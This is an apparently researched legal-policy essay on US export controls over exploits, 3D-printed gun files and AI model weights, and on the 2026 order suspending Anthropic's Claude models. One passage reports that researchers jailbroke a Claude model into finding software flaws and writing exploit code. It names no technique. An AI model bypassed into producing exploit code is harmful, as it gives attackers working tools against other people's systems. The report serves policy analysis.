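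Another gap involves government recipients. The exemption for know-how applies to any kind of recipient, but it doesn't cover the tools that deliver or direct an exploit. Sending such a tool to a government agency in one of the listed countries generally requires a license, even to help the agency repair a flaw. The restriction also covers people acting on a government's behalf. In an example from BIS, an American trains a foreign company's defenders to respond to attacks. ACE would cover training the company's staff, but the trainer may need a license if local officials and their technical advisers also attend.

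One company told BIS that the restriction would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, because the company would have to check them for government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the restriction because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a consultant. BIS's concern is reasonable, although the same government could download any tool whose maker had published it.

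The exemption therefore continues to reward publishing the tools themselves. If BIS refuses a license for an attack tool, the developer can still release it to everyone under the general test.

Finally, export law cannot make a company fix its software after a private report. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) describes a talk in which Kendra Albert argued that the legal agreements around disclosure silence researchers and let companies leave flaws unfixed. A researcher who has signed no such agreement can threaten to publish if the company does nothing. A law that required permission to publish exploits would weaken that threat and give companies less reason to act on private reports.

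## Files for 3D-printed guns

American export law leaves researchers free to publish exploits, but since May 2021 it has required a license to post certain gun files on the open internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses, and its policy is to refuse them. The files contain instructions for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine to make a working firearm or its main part.

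The rule grew out of a dispute between the State Department and Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit led by Cody Wilson that promotes access to guns.

### The files and the letter of May 2013

In late 2012 Defense Distributed began posting gun designs that anyone in the world could download free. The best known was the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Cody Wilson, the group's founder, fired one in 2013 and put the design online. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days.

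On May 8, 2013, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed, warning that it might have released military technical data without the approval required under the ITAR. The department told the group to take the files down during a review. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay, as Judge Davis noted in the Fifth Circuit's majority opinion in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

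Defense Distributed asked the State Department in June 2013 to decide whether the ITAR covered its files, and in September 2014 it sought approval to release more files, according to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015). The regulations allow 45 days for a decision on coverage, but the department took almost two years and kept most of the files under ITAR control.

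The new files included instructions for milling the lower receiver, the part of an AR-15 rifle that holds the other parts together. It is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and it normally carries the serial number. Someone who makes a receiver at home can usually buy the remaining parts anonymously and assemble a rifle that the police cannot trace. Davis wrote that Americans could lawfully do this for their own use, and that the case concerned only whether the group could give the instructions to the whole world.

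### The dispute over advance approval

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. They argued that people don't need the government's approval to publish unclassified information they created themselves. The ITAR do not control information in the public domain, and the plaintiffs said the State Department was reading this exclusion too narrowly.

The department replied that the exclusion covers only information that is already public, and that anyone who wants to put new technical data into the public domain must get approval first. It also treated posting a file online as an export, because foreigners could download it. On this reading, a holder cannot escape the ITAR by publishing, although publishing is usually enough to escape the EAR.

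Judge Edith Jones, who dissented from Davis's opinion, found the department's position incoherent. She reasoned that if disclosing data to a foreigner inside the United States is an export, then so is putting a book with the same data in a public library, even though the ITAR list libraries as part of the public domain. She also quoted a department official who had testified in Daniel Bernstein's encryption lawsuit that the regulations did not require review before scientists published. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Justice Department lawyers had repeatedly warned that requiring such review would probably be unconstitutional for most unclassified data.

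Jones added that the State Department had never before taken action against anyone for posting files online. The Customs Service, not the State Department, had investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP.

In June 2015, during the lawsuit, the department proposed adding its interpretation to the ITAR, but the older definition remains. Jones's argument is stronger for the bookstores and libraries on the definition's list than for the internet.

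### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The trial court refused to suspend the approval requirement while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one, without deciding whether the requirement violated the First Amendment.

Davis compared the harm from a mistake in each direction. If the court wrongly left the requirement in place, Defense Distributed would lose its rights temporarily but could still publish later. New files posted after a wrongful suspension "would never go away," even if the government eventually won. The plaintiffs objected that the Liberator was already on The Pirate Bay. Davis answered that they planned to release many more files, so most of the potential harm had not yet happened.

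This reasoning supports restraining new files much better than it does restraining the old ones. It also depends on the new files having been dangerous enough to justify the restraint. Fifth Circuit judges who disagreed with the ruling complained in a later opinion that it relied on "a mere assertion of a national security interest." The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

### From the settlement to the new rule

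In 2018 the State Department reversed its position and agreed in a settlement to let Defense Distributed publish the files. Washington and several other states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan that summer. In 2019 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully.

Meanwhile, the government was preparing to move most firearms that are not fully automatic from the ITAR to the EAR. Under its May 2018 proposal, the general EAR test would have applied to gun files, so posting a file would have freed it from control. BIS received nearly 3,000 comments on the whole proposal. Many commenters warned that criminals and terrorists abroad could print untraceable guns. A few supported the general test, arguing that information about guns was too widely available to control.

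The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had thought its ordinary rules were adequate, but the comments changed its mind. In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), BIS went ahead with the transfer and added paragraph (c) to section 734.7, the section that exempts published material.

A group of states sued again, and in March 2020 another judge in Seattle ordered the State Department to keep the files under the ITAR. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such changes to the munitions list. The trial judge in Philip Karn's case had said much the same in the 1990s. The transfer took full effect on May 26, according to the Federal Register (2021).

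### What section 734.7(c) covers

A file remains subject to the EAR, even though it is public, if it meets three conditions in the current text in the eCFR:

1. It is software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver under one of four control-list entries. These cover most rifles and pistols that are not fully automatic. Data for fully automatic weapons stays under the ITAR.
2. Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format.
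3. It is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, milling machine or similar equipment that will use it to make the frame, receiver or complete firearm.

The third condition clearly covers G-code, the step-by-step commands that drive a particular machine. People usually share 3D-printing designs as computer-aided design (CAD) files, which describe an object's shape and which another program converts into commands. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), a CAD file also counts if software can convert it with minimal or no further input from the operator. Without this interpretation, people could avoid the rule by leaving out one automatic step. But it makes the boundary less clear, because "minimal" input may mean different things to a beginner and an experienced machinist.

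The paragraph does not cover files for a barrel or trigger alone, drawings that a person has to interpret, written explanations of how guns work, or books and magazines. The four entries also leave out pump-action shotguns.

The table shows how the rules apply to an American who has a print-ready file for an AR-15 lower receiver.

| What the holder does | Export license |
|---|---|
| Posts the file on an open website | Required, with a policy of denial |
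| Posts it on a site that admits only people it has confirmed are US or Canadian nationals in those two countries | Not required |
| Sends it to a factory in Germany | Required, with case-by-case review |
| Mails it to another American inside the United States | Not required |
| Prints the code in a book | Not required |

BIS has reversed the usual incentive for these files. A company has a reasonable chance of getting a license to share a design with one foreign partner, but almost no chance of getting one to publish it to the world. BIS reasons that posting a file openly sends it to every embargoed country and banned recipient at once. A website operator cannot avoid the rule just by asking visitors to declare that they are American, and must take further steps to check.

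A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in July has made the scope of section 734.7(c) less certain by setting November 20 as the date for BIS to take over export controls on many firearm silencers from the State Department. The paragraph mentions firearms, frames and receivers, but not silencers. The new rule describes no amendment to section 734.7, and it treats silencers as parts or accessories when it sets out license exceptions. However, BIS said in 2020 that it had aligned the paragraph with the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm, which includes silencers. If the paragraph does not cover silencers, posting a print-ready silencer file would free the file from the EAR once the transfer takes effect.

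### Why the line is drawn at machine-ready files

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the military usefulness of printed guns "is not significant," but it was worried about arms trafficking, terrorism and the difficulty of tracing homemade weapons. A file that a machine can execute adds to those risks because using it takes less skill than working from a drawing. Posting the file online increases them further because strangers anywhere can obtain it without leaving a record.

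BIS also had legal and practical reasons to keep the rule narrow. It did not want to regulate the books on gunmaking that libraries already held. It controlled only files that can cause a machine to make a gun, hoping to avoid restricting the discussion of ideas.

The exemption for books repeats the distinction between paper and disk from the encryption cases and has the same weakness. A publisher could print the G-code for a gun receiver, and a reader abroad could scan it. This loophole matters less than it did for PGP, because anyone willing to break the law can already find gun files online.

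### The free-speech objection

EFF argued to the Fifth Circuit that design files are speech and that the government therefore cannot make Americans get an export license before posting them. The Cato Institute argued in a Supreme Court brief that the ITAR restricted speech based on its content, and it also attacked the State Department's broad definition of "export."

Jones agreed with much of this. She wrote that the approval system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set deadlines that they ignored, and left courts little room to correct them. She also thought it covered far too much. An amateur gunsmith discussing a new design on a blog might need approval, and at the hearing the government's lawyers would not say definitively whether someone could post technical data already in a library book.

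The government answers that these files do more than communicate. The State Department argued that they let a user make gun parts "at the push of a button." BIS likewise maintains that limiting functional files does not violate the First Amendment. Jones replied that a CAD file does nothing by itself. The user also needs a printer, conversion software, materials and some knowledge of finishing and assembling the parts, so she thought the file differed from a blueprint only in degree.

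She was right about that, but the degree affects the risk, because someone who cannot follow a blueprint may be able to operate a printer. Section 734.7(c) also resolves much of her complaint about breadth, since the gunsmith's blog post and the library book now fall outside the EAR. It does not resolve the objection to prior restraint, because a person must still ask permission before posting gun files, and a policy of denial makes asking almost pointless. Neither the encryption rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* nor the Fifth Circuit settled whether that is constitutional.

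### What happened to the files

The State Department's letter changed what Defense Distributed released. Between the letter and the 2016 ruling, the group posted no new gun files and waited for approval. An organization with a known address, a business to protect and a pending lawsuit has good reason to obey such a letter.

The letter did much less to limit the supply of files. All the designs the group had taken down were still on file-sharing sites in 2016. Other people had also kept working on printable guns, and Jones cited a November 2015 report about a printable revolver. American law is hard to enforce against an anonymous designer abroad or a foreign website.

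It is unclear whether BIS has punished anyone under section 734.7(c). Its FAQs, issued two days after the transfer took full effect, mention no cases but list penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. Later disputes have also involved other laws. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state, and Defense Distributed challenged that law. The group won an injunction in August 2026, but TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the injunction concerned when an unfinished part becomes a firearm, not who may publish a file.

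The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its FAQs that files for 3D-printed guns remain controlled however many times people have downloaded them. Even if the bureau licensed one person to post a file, anyone else would need a separate license to repost it. One party's release therefore does not free everyone else's copies from control, whereas under the general test it would.

This approach removes the legal reward for publishing, but it cannot withdraw a file that is already public. Someone who reposts the Liberator today adds little to the danger, yet risks the same penalties as someone who releases a new and better design. The restriction is easier to justify for the new design, because it may delay the design's spread.

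BIS was also unusually well placed to impose the restriction. It says the State Department had never authorized anyone to post these files, so nobody had lawfully relied on an exemption that BIS later removed. If BIS withdrew the exemption from files that people had lawfully published for years, it would have to decide how to treat everyone who had already built on them.

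## The 2025 US rule on AI model weights

When BIS wrote an export control for AI models in January 2025, it exempted published models, although it had refused to exempt published gun files. The exemption also went further than the general test, because one company's decision to publish a powerful model could exempt its competitors' unpublished models.

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers let the public download the weights, and these models are called open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access to the model over the internet.

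The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned advanced chips, for which it set export quotas by country, and a much shorter part covered models.

### What control entry 4E091 covered

The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

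The rule shows how to count operations for a very simple model. For each item of data, training takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more per weight to correct the weights, so the total is six times the number of weights times the number of items. By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion items of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. The count also includes later training to adapt a finished model, but not data collection.

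BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if any became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because controls on weaker models would have been ineffective: companies already stored them around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten national security much easier. The rule's examples include helping people without special training make biological or chemical weapons.

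BIS controlled the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Other developers can often find a model's basic design in public documents or work it out themselves, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, and a thief who copies them can send them anywhere.

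### Who would have needed a license

Entry 4E091 required a license to send the weights to any other country. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and presume denial for all other countries.

Exceptions removed most of this burden from American companies. The rule put no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could keep weights in most other countries without a license, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The company had to store them in a facility that met certain security standards, and it could not use the exception in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Such companies did not need deemed-export licenses for their foreign engineers either.

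A large American developer that sold access to its model therefore had little to gain under this rule by publishing the weights. The rule mainly burdened developers who were based outside the favored countries or wanted to give weights to organizations that were. It also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to the EAR.

Suppose a Brazilian company rents computers in Virginia and trains a closed model there with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company needs a US license to export its own weights to Brazil, which BIS will presumably refuse. The rule also directs the cloud provider to ask whether the customer plans to export the weights. But the company needs no license to post the weights on a public website, where anyone can download them, including the company itself in São Paulo.

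As a middle course, the company could have let a hundred vetted researchers download the weights if they agreed not to share them. Because of that condition, the weights would not have counted as published, and the company would have needed a license for any foreign researcher not covered by an exception.

Publication also affected how developers counted operations. Many developers train new models partly on text written by an older model. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from one such model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model as well. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing either the data or the older model's weights.

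### Why BIS left published weights free

Under a note to entry 4E091, the entry does not control published weights, "in accordance with § 734.7." Even without the note, the general test for published material would have excluded them unless BIS had made an exception.

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling the weights of open models. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because the open models had been trained with less computation and partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret.

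BIS concluded that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh" the risks. Small research groups could use open weights to study model safety and defenses against cyberattacks. BIS said small companies could build products that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make, and that many of the best translation applications had come from such companies. Governments and independent researchers could also examine an open model's risks for themselves. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider what to do if they grew.

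This reasoning is about the open models that existed in January 2025, but the exemption also covered any published later. If a developer had published a model trained with ten times the compute threshold, its weights would immediately have stopped being subject to the EAR, whatever BIS thought of the risks.

### The floating threshold

A second note exempted some closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), that the rule did not control closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published the weights of a sufficiently advanced model. China's 2026 draft export controls include a similar threshold.

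The binding text does not compare how powerful the models are. It exempts a closed model if its developer used fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. Working out this number takes three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks, or standard tests. The note does not say which ones.
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to match that model with the most efficient published methods. This may be fewer than the model's own developer used.
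3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The number was not supposed to fall when researchers found more efficient methods. Otherwise, a company could have sent weights abroad legally and found a year later that similar exports needed a license. A developer could apply the test itself, using BIS guidance or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling.

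BIS reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse an advanced model would bother to steal a closed one if they could download a better one. This reasoning extends the futility argument for publication exemptions from the published item to everything that item makes obsolete. BIS also wanted to reduce the rule's burden on developers of closed models, and it expected foreign developers to keep releasing more powerful models.

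The argument works best for closed models that are weaker than an open model at everything. A closed model can do worse than an open one on a combination of general tests and still be better at a particular dangerous task, such as designing proteins. Someone who wanted a model for that task would still have a reason to steal the closed one.

### Models derived from published ones

Developers often start from an open-weight model and train it further, for example on medical records or text in a particular language. BIS did not want to control every adapted model that a company kept private, because people may need this extra training to put open models to good use.

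Under the first note to 4E091, a model derived from a published one stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the floating-threshold number, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation's figure is binding.

The fixed figure is a quarter of 10²⁶, so it would have set the limit until the floating threshold passed 10²⁶. After that, the percentage would have set the limit, and developers could have added more training as open models improved.

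The test measures how much training a developer adds, not what the model learns from it. A developer might give an open model a dangerous new skill using a small set of secret laboratory data and far fewer operations than the limit. The rule would not control the resulting weights, even though nobody else could obtain an equivalent.

### An example with invented models

Suppose the best published model falls short of the 10²⁶ threshold. One company has trained a closed model, Alder, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival has trained another, Birch, with 1.5 × 10²⁶. Both models are subject to 4E091. The rival then publishes Birch, which becomes the most advanced open-weight model, and nobody has published a more efficient way to match it. The floating threshold is therefore 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the limit on extra training is a quarter of that, or 3.75 × 10²⁵.

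Two other companies download Birch, train it further and keep the resulting models private. One uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations and calls its model Cedar. The other uses 4 × 10²⁵ and calls its model Dogwood.

| Model | Total operations | Before Birch is public | After Birch is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, closed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Exempt from 4E091 |
| Birch, published by its developer | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Outside the EAR |
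| Cedar, Birch plus 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Does not exist | Exempt from 4E091 |
| Dogwood, Birch plus 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Does not exist | Controlled |

Alder's developer has done nothing, but it can now sell the weights to a hospital group in Brazil without the license that BIS would probably have refused the day before. Birch is entirely outside the EAR, but Alder is still subject to it, so rules on embargoed countries and banned recipients continue to apply to Alder.

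The result depends on how efficiently the rival trained Birch. If published methods could match Birch with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise only to that number, and Alder would remain controlled.

The wording also allows a result that BIS probably did not intend. Suppose Alder's developer has secret training methods that make Alder better than Birch even though Alder was trained with fewer operations. Alder is still exempt, because the test counts operations. This could easily have happened, since BIS wrote that secret methods let closed developers get more from the same computation. The rule might therefore have exempted closed models that were more capable than any the public could download and well worth stealing.

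A developer that owned both models and considered Birch obsolete could have published Birch just to free Alder from control.

### Arguments over the open-weight exclusion

BIS justified its control on closed weights with the example of a terrorist group that could use a model permanently once it obtained a copy of the weights. Publication would give the weights to that group and to everyone else. A critic of the exclusion would therefore say that the rule tried to prevent leaks but let the developer cause the same harm by choosing to publish.

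The floating threshold strengthens this objection. Once someone publishes a strong model, developers of weaker closed models are usually freed from the controls without publishing anything. The rule therefore mainly rewards publication by developers whose models are ahead of every open one, and their releases would add most to the danger. No American agency would control when the threshold rose. The definition of "published" doesn't depend on nationality, so a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from the controls by publishing a better one.

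A defender of the rule would answer that few frontier developers had reason to publish their weights just to avoid a license. They made money by selling access to their models, which the rule did not restrict, and BIS observed that they guarded their best weights closely. Requiring a license to publish weights would have invited a First Amendment challenge without stopping any known release above the threshold. It would also have risked the benefits that BIS saw in open models.

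The floating threshold also has a reasonable defense. Without it, an American company might need a license to sell a foreign customer weights that were worse than those the customer could download for free. The customer would take the free model instead, so the license requirement would protect nobody.

The defenders are probably right about the leading American companies in early 2025. Their case is weaker for a developer that wanted to share weights widely anyway, or for a foreign one that could no longer move its own weights home. The rule also gave BIS no way to act on the monitoring it promised. If officials concluded that the next open model would be too dangerous, they would have had to change the regulation before its developer posted the weights. After that, the weights could not be recalled, and closed models below the new threshold would already be exempt from control.

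### Never enforced, but in force until November 2026

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. Officials called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler replacement. They objected to the rule as a whole, not to the exemption for open weights.

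The announcement did not repeal the rule. The web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, and the PDF said it had "initiated" one. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect." It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Lawyers at Pillsbury warned that no legally valid action had exempted anyone from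 complying. When the government issued an order to Anthropic in June 2026, the 2025 rule had still not been repealed or enforced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on foreign companies' remote access to chips. In the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency states that the earlier rule "has never been enforced." The repeal removed entry 4E091 but left some of the chip provisions in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

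Entry 4E091 was therefore law for 22 months without testing how developers respond to a publication exemption. For the first four months, nobody had to comply. After that, the department had publicly promised not to punish anyone who didn't. A developer could share closed weights abroad without expecting a penalty under the entry, so it had almost nothing to gain by publishing them. Companies' decisions to release or withhold weights during this period are not evidence of whether the exemption encouraged dangerous releases.

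## US restrictions on closed AI models in 2026 and the exemption for open ones

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department did this through a letter to one company, Anthropic, about two closed models that customers used over the internet, rather than through the 2025 rule on model weights. In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for reviewing the most capable closed models before release. The plan left out open-weight models, so developers that released their weights to the public would face less scrutiny than those that kept them private.

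### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

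Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12. He told the company it would need a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

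The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaws found using the jailbreak as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If that is right, the government cut off access to a closed model for something that foreigners could do without it.

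Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government did not publish its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined its safeguards before and after the changes the company made in response, and found them extraordinarily strong.

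On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which let a list of organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Export law usually makes limited sharing harder than publication, but here the government approved a small group of users while keeping the public service closed.

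Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

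While Fable was still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration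 cleared a broad launch on July 8.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI received its own export order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is a reasonable inference, though OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the best route to a broad release.

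### "Is informed" letters and the grounds cited

The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company privately that a certain kind of export now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, whereas BIS ordinarily publishes a proposed rule and considers comments before making it final.

BIS had sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign person in the world. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review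 export license applications.

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get it. The letter warned of that risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

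Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the warning. But the law firm found no precedent for using a provision tied to specific countries against every foreigner everywhere. Applied that way, the provision covers a Canadian lawyer using Fable to draft contracts as well as Russian military intelligence, though the two pose very different risks. The government could answer that Anthropic cannot tell from an account who is using it, but the government did not explain in the letter which military uses it had in mind.

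The other legal basis was a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same part of the act provides for interagency consultation and public notice. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House asked whether the department had taken those steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them.

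### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if BIS has the authority to control an AI model, it still has to show that Anthropic was exporting it. When an engineer in Toronto sends Fable a question, computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud providers run the model and send back an answer, so the engineer never receives a copy of the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes among the model's weights, the dangerous answers it might give, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only people who can obtain them, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

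Some answers could also count as exports. The EAR control information needed to develop or use certain listed items, including some tools for attacking computers. If Fable explained to a customer abroad how to build such a tool, the explanation might be controlled technology. That could justify restricting particular kinds of answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block controlled answers. The letter named the models but did not argue that the filters were unreliable or identify any listed item that the models' answers would help someone build.

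Access to the running model is the hardest to treat as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, starts from the rule on deemed exports, which covers releases to foreigners inside the United States. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable customer sees an answer but learns nothing directly about the weights or design that produced it.

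BIS's earlier advice also supports the critics on customers outside the country. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website after the letter.

The government's best reply is that a customer who asks a model enough questions can copy some of its abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do it to its models.

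The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, yet under the EAR, giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answer a release of the model.

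Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for letting BIS control the model. It is a weaker argument that Anthropic exports the model whenever a foreigner asks it a question, and the critics have the better case under the rules as written.

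### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to act. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency already claims.

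If the bill became law, BIS could more easily require a license before a person in Toronto used a closed model hosted in Virginia. But published weights are not subject to the EAR, so a foreign customer could presumably still rent computers in Virginia and run an open-weight model on them, unless BIS restricted that access.

The bill would therefore give most developers a new reason to publish their model weights. On the traditional reading of the rules, a company that only sells access to its model has almost no export burden. Under the bill, serving foreign customers could create one, and publishing the weights would remove it.

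### Whether section 734.7 offered Anthropic a way out

The Harvard essay calls section 734.7 "a plausible out" for Anthropic because the section exempts widely disseminated software. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which sounds like wide dissemination.

The section treats technology or software as published only when the public can get the thing itself and is free to pass it on. Its example of a subscription that anyone can buy does not help Anthropic, even though anyone could subscribe to Fable. A magazine subscriber receives a copy and can lend it to a neighbor, but Fable subscribers receive only answers to questions and could not run the model on a private computer or give it to someone else.

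| What the developer offers | What people receive | Are the weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Online use for chosen partners, as with Mythos 5 | Answers | No |
| Online use for anyone, as with Fable 5 | Answers | Almost certainly not |
| A copy of the weights for partners who may not share it | The model | No |
| A copy of the weights for anyone, with no limits on sharing | The model | Yes |

Anthropic could have argued that if each answer releases the model's technology, as the government claimed, then a service that answers everybody has published that technology. But no collection of answers amounts to the weights. A stronger argument would have been that Anthropic had released nothing, although that would also mean it had published nothing.

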